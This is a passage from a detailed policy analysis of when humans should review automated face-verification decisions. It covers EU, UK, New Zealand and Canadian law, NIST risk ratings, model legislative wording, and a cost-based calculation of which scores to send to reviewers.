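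A bank that relies on matching on the customer's phone might qualify, but one that keeps customers' photographs on its own server would not, because it can look at them. The amendment would therefore encourage a design that protects privacy but leaves reviewers with no faces to compare.

The new exception would make it lawful to process the face data, but it would not automatically permit a significant decision without a human. Article 22(4) separately restricts what an organisation may decide with those data, and the only exceptions it currently lists are explicit consent and substantial public interest. If legislators want verification under the customer's control to support fully automated refusals, they need to amend that list as well. Otherwise, they should state clearly that the new exception does not allow such refusals, because a bank could easily mistake permission to process the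 data for permission to automate the decision.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that both bodies opposed a narrower definition of personal data. Under the Commission's definition, information would not be personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. A supplier that scored face templates without knowing the customers' names could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it, which would have weakened the protection in SCHUFA. The member states decided to keep the existing definition.

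The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the position adds safeguards to the exception for biometric verification. Neither this summary nor White's mentions Article 22, so the June recital shows the direction of the Council's thinking but may not match its final wording.

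Talks on a final text can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), that was still to come on 24 November. The current Article 22 applies in full until the amendments become law.

### Review before the decision and review on request

Requiring review before a decision prevents the harm and protects people who would never complain. Reviewing decisions only on request takes far less staff time, but people have to know they can ask and then wait for an answer. Under Article 22, an organisation must involve a human before it decides unless an exception applies. If it relies on explicit consent, it can let the software decide and provide human review afterwards to anyone who asks.

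The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request under Article 22, and the organisation can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous. A bank could therefore meet the deadline and still leave a customer without her account for several weeks. A rule on account recovery needs its own deadline, set in hours or days.

The EU's Platform Work Directive uses both kinds of review for couriers and drivers. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) describes its rules on human oversight and review as additional to the GDPR. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can then ask the platform to review the decision and must receive a reasoned reply within two weeks. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive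 does not specify whether a selfie check that blocks a courier for ten minutes "restricts" his account, but a block that lasts all evening surely does.

Ponce Del Castillo warns that weaker GDPR rights could still harm these workers, who rely on those rights to find out what the platform's software did. A courier might keep his right to a review but lack the evidence he needs to win.

New Zealand and Canada rely more on what the organisation does in advance. New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code came into force in November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. The code covers both verification and identification. An organisation must adopt reasonable safeguards and establish that its use of biometrics is necessary and proportionate. The privacy commissioner's guidance treats human oversight as one possible safeguard, so whether a bank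 needs reviewers depends on the risk and on its other protections. New Zealand has no equivalent of Article 22, and a customer refused by the software has no general right to a human decision.

Canada's privacy commissioner published biometrics guidance for businesses and for federal institutions in August 2025. It presents human involvement as a way to limit the harm from inaccurate results. But guidance can only explain existing law, and Canada's federal private-sector law contains no general right to human review. Québec's private-sector law goes further by letting people ask for the reasons behind an exclusively automated decision and put their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

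| Rules | Human before the decision | Human on request |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Required if no exception applies | Required if the organisation relies on a contract or consent |
| UK GDPR, biometric data | Required without explicit consent or a qualifying public interest | Required for significant automated decisions |
| Platform Work Directive | Required to restrict, suspend or terminate an account | Required, with a reply within two weeks |
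| New Zealand's code | A possible safeguard | No general right |
| Canadian federal guidance | A possible safeguard | No general right |
| Québec's private-sector law | Not generally required | Required for exclusively automated decisions |

All these rules work best for people whom the software refuses. If it accepts an impostor, the customer whose account he enters has had no chance to ask for a review, because she took no selfie and received no refusal. Article 22 might cover her, since the decision to let him in plainly affects her, but the software analysed his face, not hers. Even if a court ruled that Article 22 covers her, a right to contest the decision would not return her savings. Her protection depends more on the GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data secure, which may require a bank to check some acceptances before it allows access to the account.

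## Deciding which uses and which cases are high-risk

If a bank had staff check every acceptance, most of the customers they saw would be genuine, and people are worst at noticing impostors when impostors are rare. The bank therefore has to choose which decisions staff review, and a legislator has to decide how much of that choice to leave to the bank. Both can start by asking how mistakes in each use affect people. Within a high-risk use, they can then look for signs that the software may have made a mistake on an individual attempt.

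Whether a use is high-risk and whether a particular case is high-risk are separate questions. Account recovery is a high-risk use because a mistake can cost someone their savings, but most attempts come from the rightful owner in decent light and need no reviewer. A suspicious attempt to open an office locker is a high-risk case in a low-risk use, and the employee can go to reception instead.

### Classifying the use

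A use is one kind of decision about one group of people. A bank that runs the same software for customer logins, account recovery and its own system administrators has three uses to classify. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the chapter of its identity guidelines on choosing how strict a check should be, has agencies rate each group of users separately by what its members can do. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of a tax website where citizens check their own returns, tax preparers file for clients, and administrators grant access rights.

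For each use, the operator should begin by asking what a person who is wrongly refused cannot do while locked out, and what harm follows. The answer should describe someone for whom a lockout would be especially harmful, such as a customer whose rent is due.

The harm from a false acceptance usually falls on someone who is not at the camera. Temoshok and colleagues require agencies to identify everyone whom a failure could hurt, including people who never use the service. If an intruder reaches the controls of a water treatment plant, for instance, the people who drink the water are at risk. Rules also need to do more when an operator's mistakes cost other people money, because that operator has much less reason to prevent them than a shop that pays for its own fraud losses.

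The next factor is how quickly and completely the operator can undo each error. A wrongful refusal is serious if correcting it takes longer than the person can go without access before suffering serious harm, for example if her rent is due in three days and the next branch appointment is in five. After a wrongful acceptance, a refund can restore stolen money, but the operator cannot undo the disclosure of medical records that a thief has read.

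A fallback route reduces the risk only if it works for the people who fail the face check. A code sent by text message is useless to a customer who has lost her phone. The fallback must also be about as hard for an impostor to pass as the face check, or impostors will fail the check on purpose to use the fallback.

Finally, the operator should consider how much the person depends on the service. A shopper who cannot log in to one online store can use another, but a benefits claimant has only one agency to claim from. Couriers are in between, since they may be able to work for a rival app but cannot join one in time for that night's shift.

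The answers should produce separate ratings for wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances, because the two errors need different remedies and a single rating would not show which decisions a person needs to review. A use is high-risk for refusals if a wrongful refusal can do serious harm before a correction or fallback route takes effect. It is high-risk for acceptances if an impostor can do serious harm before anyone can stop or undo it.

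The operator should rate the risk of each use as if no human reviewed its decisions. Otherwise a bank could classify account recovery as low-risk because it has reviewers, then use that rating to justify removing them.

### NIST's ratings and the AI Act's criteria

The final text of NIST's method, which Temoshok and colleagues published in July 2025, requires agencies to consider at least five categories of harm: degraded services, damaged reputation, exposed information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. Within each category, the agency rates the effect of an intruder as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). It then combines the ratings into one level for each group of users.

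The method of combining impact ratings can determine whether a person takes part at all. Suppose an agency rates an impostor's access to a benefits account as high for financial loss, moderate for exposed information and low for the other three categories. Temoshok and colleagues allow the agency to use either the highest rating, which makes the overall level high, or a weighted average. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, with equal weights, the average is 1.6, which rounds to moderate. The starting point for identity proofing is an on-site session with a trained agent at the high level, but not at the moderate level. The agency may choose either method, but it must document the method and apply it consistently. A rule on human review should require the highest rating, because averaging lets lower ratings in other categories offset a serious harm in one.

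For authentication, a high rating leads to stronger technology rather than human review. At the top level, the user must prove that she holds a cryptographic key that nobody can copy from her device, and must also enter a password or unlock the key in another way. This is sensible because the key stops an impostor who replays a perfect video, while a person comparing faces may not. But the key doesn't help a customer who has lost the device that holds it.

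The main weakness of NIST's ratings for this purpose is that they measure only what an intruder could do. In a later step, called tailoring, agencies consider legitimate users who cannot get in, looking for unacceptable barriers and for ways to serve people of all abilities and incomes. Tailoring has no low, moderate and high scale, and Temoshok and colleagues do not require an agency to change anything because of what it finds. A drafter who borrows the method should apply the same three levels to wrongful refusals.

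The AI Act covers that side better. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and gives eleven criteria for that decision. Several match the questions above, including the intensity of the harm, the number of people affected, and whether they can reasonably opt out. Others are the imbalance of power between the operator and the person, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also weigh the system's benefits and any protection existing EU law gives.

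Evidence of harm can include documented allegations. This matters for face checks because disputes such as Pa Edrissa Manjang's often settle before a court decides what went wrong.

Under Article 7, the body that writes the list of high-risk uses also considers whether a human can override the system. A company applying the list cannot use this criterion to exempt its own product. The criterion therefore does not conflict with the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls within a listed use.

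The Commission can add a use only if it belongs to one of the eight areas in Annex III and its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. There is a reasonable case for adding account recovery, because the list already includes software that assesses creditworthiness, and losing access to one's own money can be worse than being refused a loan. The Commission would probably be on safer legal ground adding it under essential services than under biometrics, where legislators expressly excluded verification.

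### Picking out the cases

Within a high-risk use, six signs suggest that an individual case needs human review. The reviewer usually needs something other than a second look at the two faces.

| Sign in the attempt | Likely problem | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score near the threshold | Either error | Account history, or a better picture |
| Repeated failure | A cause that retries do not remove, or an impostor | The date and quality of both images |
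| Attack warning | A replayed or forged video, or a false alarm | Contact through a number registered earlier |
| Old or poor reference image | False refusal | Identity documents and a new reference |
| Possible twin or close relative | False acceptance | Proof that the relative could not supply |
| Request from the person affected | Anything, including a wrong record | The person's own account of events |

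A score near the threshold is the easiest sign of a doubtful case to detect automatically. The width of the band of scores sent for human review depends on costs and error rates. The band should extend to both sides of the threshold, since a narrow acceptance can be as doubtful as a narrow refusal.

Repeated failure is informative because it should almost never happen by chance. If attempts were independent, only one genuine customer in a million would fail three times in a row at NIST's limit of one false non-match in 100. The real number will be much higher, because some causes of failure, such as an old reference photograph, persist across attempts. A third failure therefore suggests either a lasting problem with the images or an impostor, and a fourth selfie is unlikely to show which. The operator should count failures for each account across all devices and sessions. Otherwise it can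 avoid triggering human review by ending the session after two attempts and telling the customer to come back later.

A reviewer should never rely only on a face comparison after an attack warning, because a good replay shows the right face. The warning is also one of the few signs that can reveal an attack with a score far above the review band. Temoshok and colleagues describe another source of such signs among their examples of optional extra controls. An organisation scores the risk of each access attempt and proves the user's identity again if certain risk factors appear.

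The bank can tell that a customer's reference image is old long before authentication fails. It can ask customers to renew their images while they can still log in, which costs less than reviewing them after they fail. An old image alone should not send a customer to a reviewer if her score is comfortably above the band. If she fails, the reviewer should ask for documents rather than rely on the old image.

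Twins are harder to identify by match score. At the rate Grother gives for the United States, a bank with a million customers would have about 7,000 with an identical twin. Some could tell the bank themselves, and the bank could find others by looking for pairs of accounts with the same surname, address and date of birth. Having a person review every login by these customers would be excessive, so a second factor is a better precaution. Temoshok and colleagues note that some benefits programmes are more exposed to fraud within families. A sibling also knows the mother's maiden name and the name of the first pet, so the second factor has to be something else.

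A request for human review should be enough to trigger one, whatever the score. It is the only one of the six signs that does not depend on the operator's settings, so it still works if the operator has made its review band too narrow. An account holder who reports that an impostor got in should have the same right to a review as someone the system refused. Impostors can also make requests, so a request should lead to a review and not to access.

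Each extra trigger adds to the review queue. If each of the five automatic signs appeared in 2% of attempts, independently of the others, then $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%, of attempts would show at least one. At two minutes per review, a million attempts would create about 3,200 hours of work. Many signs will overlap in practice, which lowers the total, but an operator should estimate the workload before letting any single sign trigger a review.

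### Six uses classified

The table rates each use as if there were no human reviewer. In a duplicate-account search, the consequences of false matches and false non-matches are reversed, so a false match leads to a wrongful refusal.

| Use | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful acceptance | Classification | Could reasonable regulators differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | Low | Sometimes serious | Not high-risk | Hardly |
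| Border gate | Serious | Serious | High-risk | Yes |
| Bank account recovery | Serious if it lasts for days | Serious | High-risk | Hardly |
| Benefit claim | Severe | Serious | High-risk | Hardly |
| Courier's selfie before a shift | Serious if it costs the shift | Moderate | High-risk for refusals | Yes |
| Duplicate search when opening a bank account | Moderate to serious | Moderate | High-risk for refusals | Yes |

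When a phone fails to recognize its owner, the refusal is low-risk because she can enter a passcode. A false acceptance could expose her messages and bank account, but a thief would need to have the phone, and nobody is there to review the attempt. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner reaches a similar result in its guide to the country's biometrics code, *Biometric Processing Privacy Code*, which explains that the code will generally not apply to consumer devices. If a bank relies on the phone's face check to approve payments, that is a separate use, which the bank has to classify.

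A *border gate* is harder to classify. The AI Act's biometrics heading excludes the check against the passport chip, and its migration heading excludes the verification of travel documents. A regulator could add that a refused traveller only has to walk to a guard a few metres away, but that argument depends on a guard being there. Without one, a traveller could miss a flight or be stuck at the border, and an impostor who has entered the country may be impossible to find. The disagreement has little practical effect while guards supervise the gates, but it would matter if an airport wanted to run them unstaffed at night.

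*Bank account recovery* is high-risk mainly because the system may accept an impostor, who can then reset the passcode and empty the account within minutes. EU and UK payment law generally makes the bank refund payments the customer did not authorise, but a refund can take time and the bank may dispute the claim. A regulator might rate refusals as less serious at a bank where any customer can visit a branch the same day. That would change which decisions need a reviewer, but not whether the use is high-risk.

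A *benefit claim* is the clearest high-risk use of the six. The claimant needs the money for food or rent, cannot go to another provider, and may have neither a good camera nor a recent passport. If an impostor claims in her name, the state loses money and her own later claim may look like the fraudulent one.

A courier's selfie check before a shift is better treated as high-risk even if a failed match blocks the courier for only one shift, because short blocks add up and the platform controls how long they last. A regulator could reasonably reserve the high-risk category for suspensions and treat a single missed shift as a minor loss. Under NIST's ratings, several low-impact events can together count as a moderate impact, though only in the physical safety category. The same reasoning suits lost wages. A false acceptance may also send a stranger to a customer's door under someone else's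 name, which is a real but less frequent harm.

A *duplicate search* by a bank can flag an honest applicant as a fraudster. Some regulators would call the harm moderate because she could apply to another bank, but she could not do so if the first bank shared its suspicion with others. Whatever the classification, a person should check each match before the bank acts on it, as NIST requires before a provider declines an enrolment.

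Suppliers of such searches may point to Recital 53 of the AI Act, which gives duplicate detection as an example of a narrow procedural task that the Act can exempt. The European Commission's draft applies this to detecting exact copies of documents in a visa file. The draft also treats software as unlikely to qualify if it scores or ranks its input, which a face search does.

### A list, a set of criteria or a number

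A legislator can write these judgements into law by naming the uses, by stating the criteria, or by setting a number that triggers review.

| Method | Legal certainty | How an operator could evade it | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of uses | High | Describe the product as something else | Quickly, because new uses are missing |
| Set of criteria | Low until there are decided cases | Rate its own risks leniently | Slowly |
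| Numerical trigger | High if everyone measures it the same way | Adjust the system to stay just below it | Quickly for scores, slowly for hours or failed attempts |

A list can give suppliers certainty. The European Commission describes Annex III as exhaustive, so a supplier whose product is not on it knows that it has no high-risk duties under that part of the Act. But classification depends on the intended purpose, so a supplier can sell a biometric check as a convenient login while platforms use it to stop people working. Authorities can investigate a supplier that has wrongly exempted a listed system, and fine it if it did so to avoid the rules, but those powers help less against a product that was never on the list. Drafters can close part of this gap by listing the activities that a refusal prevents, such as paid work, rather than the purpose of the software.

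The Commission adds uses to Annex III through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. This is quick for legislation, but a courier who is losing shifts now could still wait months for the change.

Criteria apply to new uses immediately, but operators have to interpret them. New Zealand's code uses criteria, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's guide to it runs to 191 pages. The guide's worked examples remove much of the uncertainty. A fingerprint scan used as a second factor passes the tests of necessity and proportionality, while face recognition for paying in a school cafeteria fails both. The code excludes systems that rely solely or primarily on human analysis, so a company could be tempted to exaggerate its staff's role to avoid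 the code, though the general Privacy Act would still apply.

A law cannot sensibly name a similarity score as the trigger for human review, even though a numerical trigger looks the most certain. Each algorithm has its own scale, so a score of 0.80 may be strong evidence from one product and weak evidence from another, and an upgrade can change its meaning. A law could instead refer to the share of strangers who would reach the score, which is comparable between products if they are tested on similar images. Even then, an operator can change the setting, as Britain's police chiefs did with theirs.

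Thresholds based on what happens to people, such as three failed attempts or 24 hours without access, are more durable because they keep their meaning when the algorithm changes, and an outsider can check them without understanding the software. A rule can also make a threshold less rigid by treating it as a presumption. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, but the supplier can argue that its model should not count, and the Commission can change the figure.

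The three methods work best together. A short list gives operators certainty about the obvious uses, and published criteria let the regulator add others, including at the request of people whom a check has locked out. Numerical thresholds then set the deadlines and the number of failures that triggers review. Operators should be free to add their own uses and triggers but not to remove any, and they will need evidence for their classifications.

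### Model wording

The time periods in the wording below are policy choices, and a legislator could defend others. The review deadline is shorter for access to work than for access to money because a review the next morning would come too late for someone to work their shift.

The hardest part to write is what access a person has while a review is pending. Full access would let in any impostor who requested a review, but no access would prolong the harm to a genuine user who was wrongly rejected. The wording therefore lets existing arrangements continue and blocks only the changes a thief would want to make. For example, a bank would keep paying standing orders but refuse to add a new payee.

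Other safeguards can sometimes replace human review. A customer who is locked out but gets back in with a second factor ten minutes later doesn't need a reviewer. When the system accepts someone, requiring the account holder to confirm a risky change before it takes effect may protect them better than having a reviewer who doesn't know them compare two photographs.

1. This rule applies to biometric checks that control access to an existing financial account, a public benefit, paid work or entry to a country, and to searches for duplicate accounts. The regulator may add other uses under the published criteria. The operator may not exclude a use by describing its purpose differently.

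2. A competent person with authority to change the result must examine a case if:
   - the score falls within the review band that the operator has notified to the regulator;
   - the check has refused access to the same account three times in 24 hours, or once if the reference image is out of date or of poor quality;
   - the operator has a warning of an attack, or reason to suspect a twin or close relative;
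   - the operator intends to act on a match from a duplicate search; or
   - the person refused, or an account holder who reports an impostor, asks for an examination.

3. The reviewer must decide within 24 hours, within one hour if the check controls paid work, and before the traveller leaves the control area at a border. Further attempts do not extend the deadline.

4. Until the reviewer decides, the operator must continue the payments and services that the person already receives. It may block new payees, withdrawals above a set limit and changes to contact details or credentials. It must not report the person as a fraudster because of the biometric result alone. A new application keeps its original date. A platform that wrongly refuses a worker must pay for the lost time.

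5. The operator need not examine a refusal if the person regains access within the deadline by a second factor, an in-person check or another secure fallback route. It need not examine an acceptance if it delays the changes listed in clause 4 until the account holder confirms them through a channel registered before the attempt. Neither alternative removes the right to an examination on request.

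## Calculating which scores should go to a reviewer

Under the model wording, the operator chooses its review band and notifies the regulator, so both need a way to check whether the band is sensible or just convenient for the operator. The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate, especially the share of attempts that come from impostors and the harm a wrongful refusal does.

### A million attempts a month

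Suppose a bank's app handles a million account recovery attempts a month and impostors make 0.1% of them, or 1,000. The system exactly meets NIST's limits for proofing, with an FNMR of 1% and an FMR of 1 in 10,000. It wrongly refuses 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine attempts a month and accepts about one impostor every ten months.

Each review takes two minutes. The reviewers make mistakes at the same rates as the Sydney passport officers, accepting 14% of impostors and refusing 6% of genuine customers. Those officers compared a photograph with a student standing in front of them, whereas the bank's reviewers compare two images on a screen, so a bank should replace both rates with results from its own tests.

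| | Review every acceptance | Review every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 989,010 | 10,990 |
| Hours of work | About 33,000 | About 370 |
| Effect on genuine customers | About 59,000 more wrongly refused | About 9,400 let back in |
| Effect on impostors | About one caught each year | About 140 let in each month |

Reviewing every acceptance would take roughly 200 full-time employees. They would multiply the bank's wrongful refusals by seven and catch one impostor a year.

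Reviewing refusals does far more good for far less work, but the 140 impostors are a serious problem for a system that had been letting in about one every ten months. The figure could be lower, because the officers faced lookalikes and most impostors whom the software refuses probably don't look much like the customer. It could be higher once thieves learn that failing the selfie check gets them a human reviewer. Reviewers should therefore have to get further evidence of identity before they reverse a refusal, such as by calling a number the customer registered years ago. If that evidence cut the share of impostors they accept to 1%, about ten would get in.

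The FMR only covers impostors who show their own faces. If all 1,000 impostors hold up a video of the customer instead, and the system accepts 7% of them, the maximum NIST allows, 70 get in each month. Reviewers who still caught 86% would stop 60 of these attacks, with nearly 1,000 wrongful refusals for each attack stopped. But they would probably catch far fewer, because the video shows the customer's face. The 7% limit also doesn't cover injection attacks, for which Temoshok and colleagues set no maximum success rate. They require providers to test their detection software on known forgeries and record how many it misses.

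### The review band

Both of these policies treat all acceptances alike and all refusals alike. A bank can do better by estimating the probability $q$ that the person in each attempt is an impostor and then choosing the cheapest of three actions. Let $A$ be the cost of a false acceptance, $R$ the cost of a false refusal and $k$ the cost of a review. Reviewers accept a share $a$ of impostors and refuse a share $r$ of genuine people. The expected costs are

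$$\text{accept: } qA \qquad \text{refuse: } (1-q)R \qquad \text{review: } k + qaA + (1-q)rR$$

Review costs less than acceptance when $k + rR < q[(1-a)A + rR]$. It costs less than refusal when $q[(1-r)R + aA] < (1-r)R - k$. Together these conditions give the review band:

$$\frac{k + rR}{(1-a)A + rR} \;<\; q \;<\; \frac{(1-r)R - k}{(1-r)R + aA}$$

If a false acceptance costs £1,000, a false refusal £50 and a review £2, the band runs from about 0.6% to 24%. The table gives the expected cost of each action at five levels of suspicion.

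| Probability of an impostor | Accept | Refuse | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £1.00 | £49.95 | £5.14 | Accept |
| 1% | £10.00 | £49.50 | £6.37 | Review |
| 5% | £50.00 | £47.50 | £11.85 | Review |
| 20% | £200.00 | £40.00 | £32.40 | Review |
| 30% | £300.00 | £35.00 | £46.10 | Refuse |

Now suppose the person is a benefits claimant who could lose her home, so that a false refusal costs £5,000. The band moves to between about 26% and 97%. The upper limit rises because a wrong automatic refusal now costs so much that even very suspicious cases are worth reviewing. The lower limit rises because reviewers also refuse some genuine people. At a 20% probability, accepting costs £200 on average and a review costs £270, so the agency should pay without a review. Most of the review cost, £240, comes from the genuine claimants whom reviewers would turn away.

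An agency might reasonably hesitate to pay everyone who has a one-in-five chance of being a fraudster. The formula treats $q$ as fixed, but lenient settings attract thieves, so $A$ should include the cost of the further fraud that each successful fraud encourages.

The band exists only if

$$k < (1 - a - r)\,\frac{AR}{A+R}$$

If a false refusal costs £50, the band of scores sent to a reviewer disappears once a review costs more than about £38. If a false refusal costs £5,000, that limit rises to about £667. For an office locker, a false acceptance ($A$) might cost £20 and a false refusal ($R$) £1, and then even a £2 review is too expensive. The band also disappears, whatever a review costs, if the reviewers do no better than guessing, because $a + r$ is then 1.

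More careful reviewers can justify a higher fee. If an investigation costs £20 but makes each kind of mistake only 2% of the time, the band runs from about 2% to 42%. The software can then decide more of the mildly doubtful cases, and the investigator can take on suspicious ones that would be too risky for someone who only compares two faces.

In the bank's month, about 9% of the people refused are impostors. This is within the band of 0.6% to 24%, so reviewing every refusal pays at these prices, even with 140 impostors let in. Review stops paying if a false acceptance costs more than about £3,200, and many savings accounts hold more than that. The 70 successful attacks are only 0.007% of the people accepted, so a warning sign would justify reviewing an acceptance only if it were about 80 times as common in attacks as in genuine attempts. A new phone would be a useless sign because many people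 recovering an account have one.

### Chow's rule and fallible reviewers

Leaving a middle band of scores undecided goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer. Researchers call this the reject option, where "reject" means passing the case on, not refusing the customer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing the case on has a loss of $c$, the classifier should decide only when the probability of one class is below $c$ or above $1-c$.

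The review band becomes Chow's rule when reviewers are perfect and errors are equally costly, which means setting $a$ and $r$ to zero, $A$ and $R$ to 1 and $k$ to $c$. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that a newer method can reproduce this rule at any referral cost. But if a bank assumed perfect reviewers, its own costs would give a band from 0.2% to 96%, and reviewers who accept 14% of impostors would receive many cases that they should never see.

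*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of referral that varies from case to case. A bank could vary $R$ in the same way, setting it higher for a customer who has told the bank that her rent is due.

Chow's rule refers a case when the software is unsure. Learning to defer, a newer line of research, also considers whether the person who receives the case is likely to do better. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) estimates how likely each fraud analyst is to get each case wrong, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors within each analyst's working hours. This method cut that cost by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. The teams were made up of nine simulated analysts, and several of the researchers worked for the fraud detection company Feedzai,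 so the gain might be smaller with real reviewers. The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which a bank would already have.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that when hours are limited, the best analyst on a team should take only the hardest cases, even if she would beat her colleagues on all of them. Limited hours also change which cases should go unreviewed. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset for comparing methods of deferral, includes a simple baseline in which software declines the top 5% of cases by risk score and passes the next highest to analysts until their time runs out. With the bank's costs, that order would waste analysts' time, because reviewing a case scored at 20% saves about £8 over the best automatic decision, while reviewing one scored at 5% saves about £36. A bank short of reviewers should start with cases scored at about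 5%, where the software's two options cost nearly the same, and then move to higher and lower scores.

### From a score to a probability

All of this depends on knowing the probability $q$, and a similarity score is not a probability. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) notes that, for one type of score used in forensic comparison, the order of the scores is meaningful but their absolute values are not. Any conversion therefore has to preserve the order.

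*FairCal* (2021) describes how to do this for faces. The bank takes pairs of images that it already knows match or don't match, runs them through the algorithm, and fits a rising curve that converts scores to probabilities of a match. The result is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the pairs given an 80% probability really do match. The bank has to fit the curve to scores from the algorithm it uses, and fit it again after each upgrade.

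A set of test pairs may contain as many impostors as genuine customers, whereas the bank's month has one impostor in 1,000. The bank can correct for this by separating what the score indicates from how common impostors are. Let $p$ be the share of attempts made by impostors, $f_I(s)$ the share of impostors who get a score of about $s$, and $f_G(s)$ the share of genuine customers who do. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{f_I(s)}{f_G(s)}$$

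The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a narrow range of scores contains 10% of impostors but 0.2% of genuine customers, the ratio is 50. In the bank's month, that range would hold 100 impostors and 1,998 genuine customers, so $q$ is about 4.8%. The bank should review those cases, but the benefits agency should accept them because its review band starts at 26%. The bank's whole review band covers scores about 6 to 317 times as common among impostors as among genuine customers.

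Keeping the two parts separate also makes the system easier to adjust. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) notes that a likelihood ratio can be well calibrated across a wide range of settings, so a bank can change its costs or its estimate of $p$ without fitting a new curve. NIST's 2012 evaluation of speaker recognition required developers to submit scores as likelihood ratios, and a bank could ask its supplier to do the same.

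Realistic impostor scores are harder to collect than genuine scores. The bank can compare millions of pairs of its customers' photographs, but a thief who targets a customer he or she resembles will score higher than a random stranger, so a curve based on those pairs will make high scores look safer than they are. A single curve can also be accurate on average but wrong for a particular group. If older customers' genuine scores run low because their reference images are old, the curve will overstate the chance that they are impostors.

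Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. However, the estimates need to be accurate only near the edges of the band. The bank refuses a case whether the chance of an impostor is 40% or 80%, so mistaking one for the other doesn't change the decision.

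Comparing the results of two algorithms can improve the estimate, though checking image quality may not. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) found no significant relationship between image quality and false acceptances in children's iris scans, so filtering out bad images would not have prevented them. In 138,190 comparisons between different people, one algorithm wrongly accepted 85 and the other 97, but only three were wrongly accepted by both. Results may differ for adult faces, and lookalikes could well fool two face algorithms at once. Still, running a second algorithm costs far less than two minutes of a reviewer's time, and a disagreement between the two is a reasonable ground for referral.

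### How many impostors there are

The bank can measure its scores, but its estimate of $p$ may be little more than a guess. When it refuses someone, it rarely learns whether that person was an impostor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* describes the same problem in card payments, where a company may find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through. When the bank accepts an impostor, it finds out when the victim complains, which can take weeks, and some victims never notice.

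Refusal logs do not fill the gap. UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar in India, has explained that a "No" from its system may mean impersonation, a badly placed finger or a mistyped number. In 2021 India's public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found that UIDAI had no system for analysing what caused authentication errors. UIDAI has more than a billion people enrolled and could not tell impostors from genuine users refused by mistake, so a bank should not assume that its own logs will show the difference.

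A wrong guess can reverse the policy. The table keeps the bank's error rates and costs and changes only the share of impostors.

| Impostors among all attempts | Impostors among refusals | Let in if staff review every refusal | Cheapest treatment of the average refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 14 | Review |
| 0.1% | 9% | 140 | Review |
| 1% | 50% | 1,400 | Refuse |

The share of impostors also changes over time, because a gang that finds a weakness may send thousands of attempts in a week. A bank should calculate its review band using low, middle and high estimates of that share, and be most cautious about cases that would be treated differently depending on the estimate. It can improve the middle estimate by investigating a random sample of refusals thoroughly enough to establish who each person was.

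### What another selfie is worth

If failures were independent, letting people try again might be an easy substitute for review, because three attempts would let in all but one genuine customer in a million.

But some people fail more often than others. Suppose that 1% of customers fail half of their attempts, perhaps because their reference photographs are old, and the rest fail about 0.5% of theirs. The overall FNMR is still 1%, but a customer who has just failed has about a 25% chance of failing again, rather than 1%, and about one customer in 800 fails three times in a row. If each of the bank's 999,000 genuine attempts came from a different customer, about 1,250 customers would still be locked out after three tries, instead of about one if failures were independent.

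To describe such differences, George Doddington and colleagues called people who easily match their own records "sheep" and people who are hard to match "goats", a scheme summarised in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022). In the iris study, lasting differences between the children accounted for about 65% of the variation in how well the system performed. But someone who is hard to match on one system may be easy to match on another. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) reports 12 tests on one set of iris images, in which the boundaries between the groups were unstable and depended on the system's settings. So a bank should try a new reference image or a different method rather than label a customer as permanently hard to match.

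India's experience with fingerprints supports this, although the figures should be interpreted carefully. Usha Ramanathan, an academic and activist who has studied Aadhaar since 2009, cites a 2012 UIDAI trial in which 96.5% of people could authenticate with their best finger within three attempts. It is more plausible that some people's fingerprints rarely work than that the attempts were independent, which would imply that a single attempt failed about a third of the time. The trial did judge some residents unsuitable for reliable fingerprint authentication. It also found that retries helped, because people learned to place their fingers properly.

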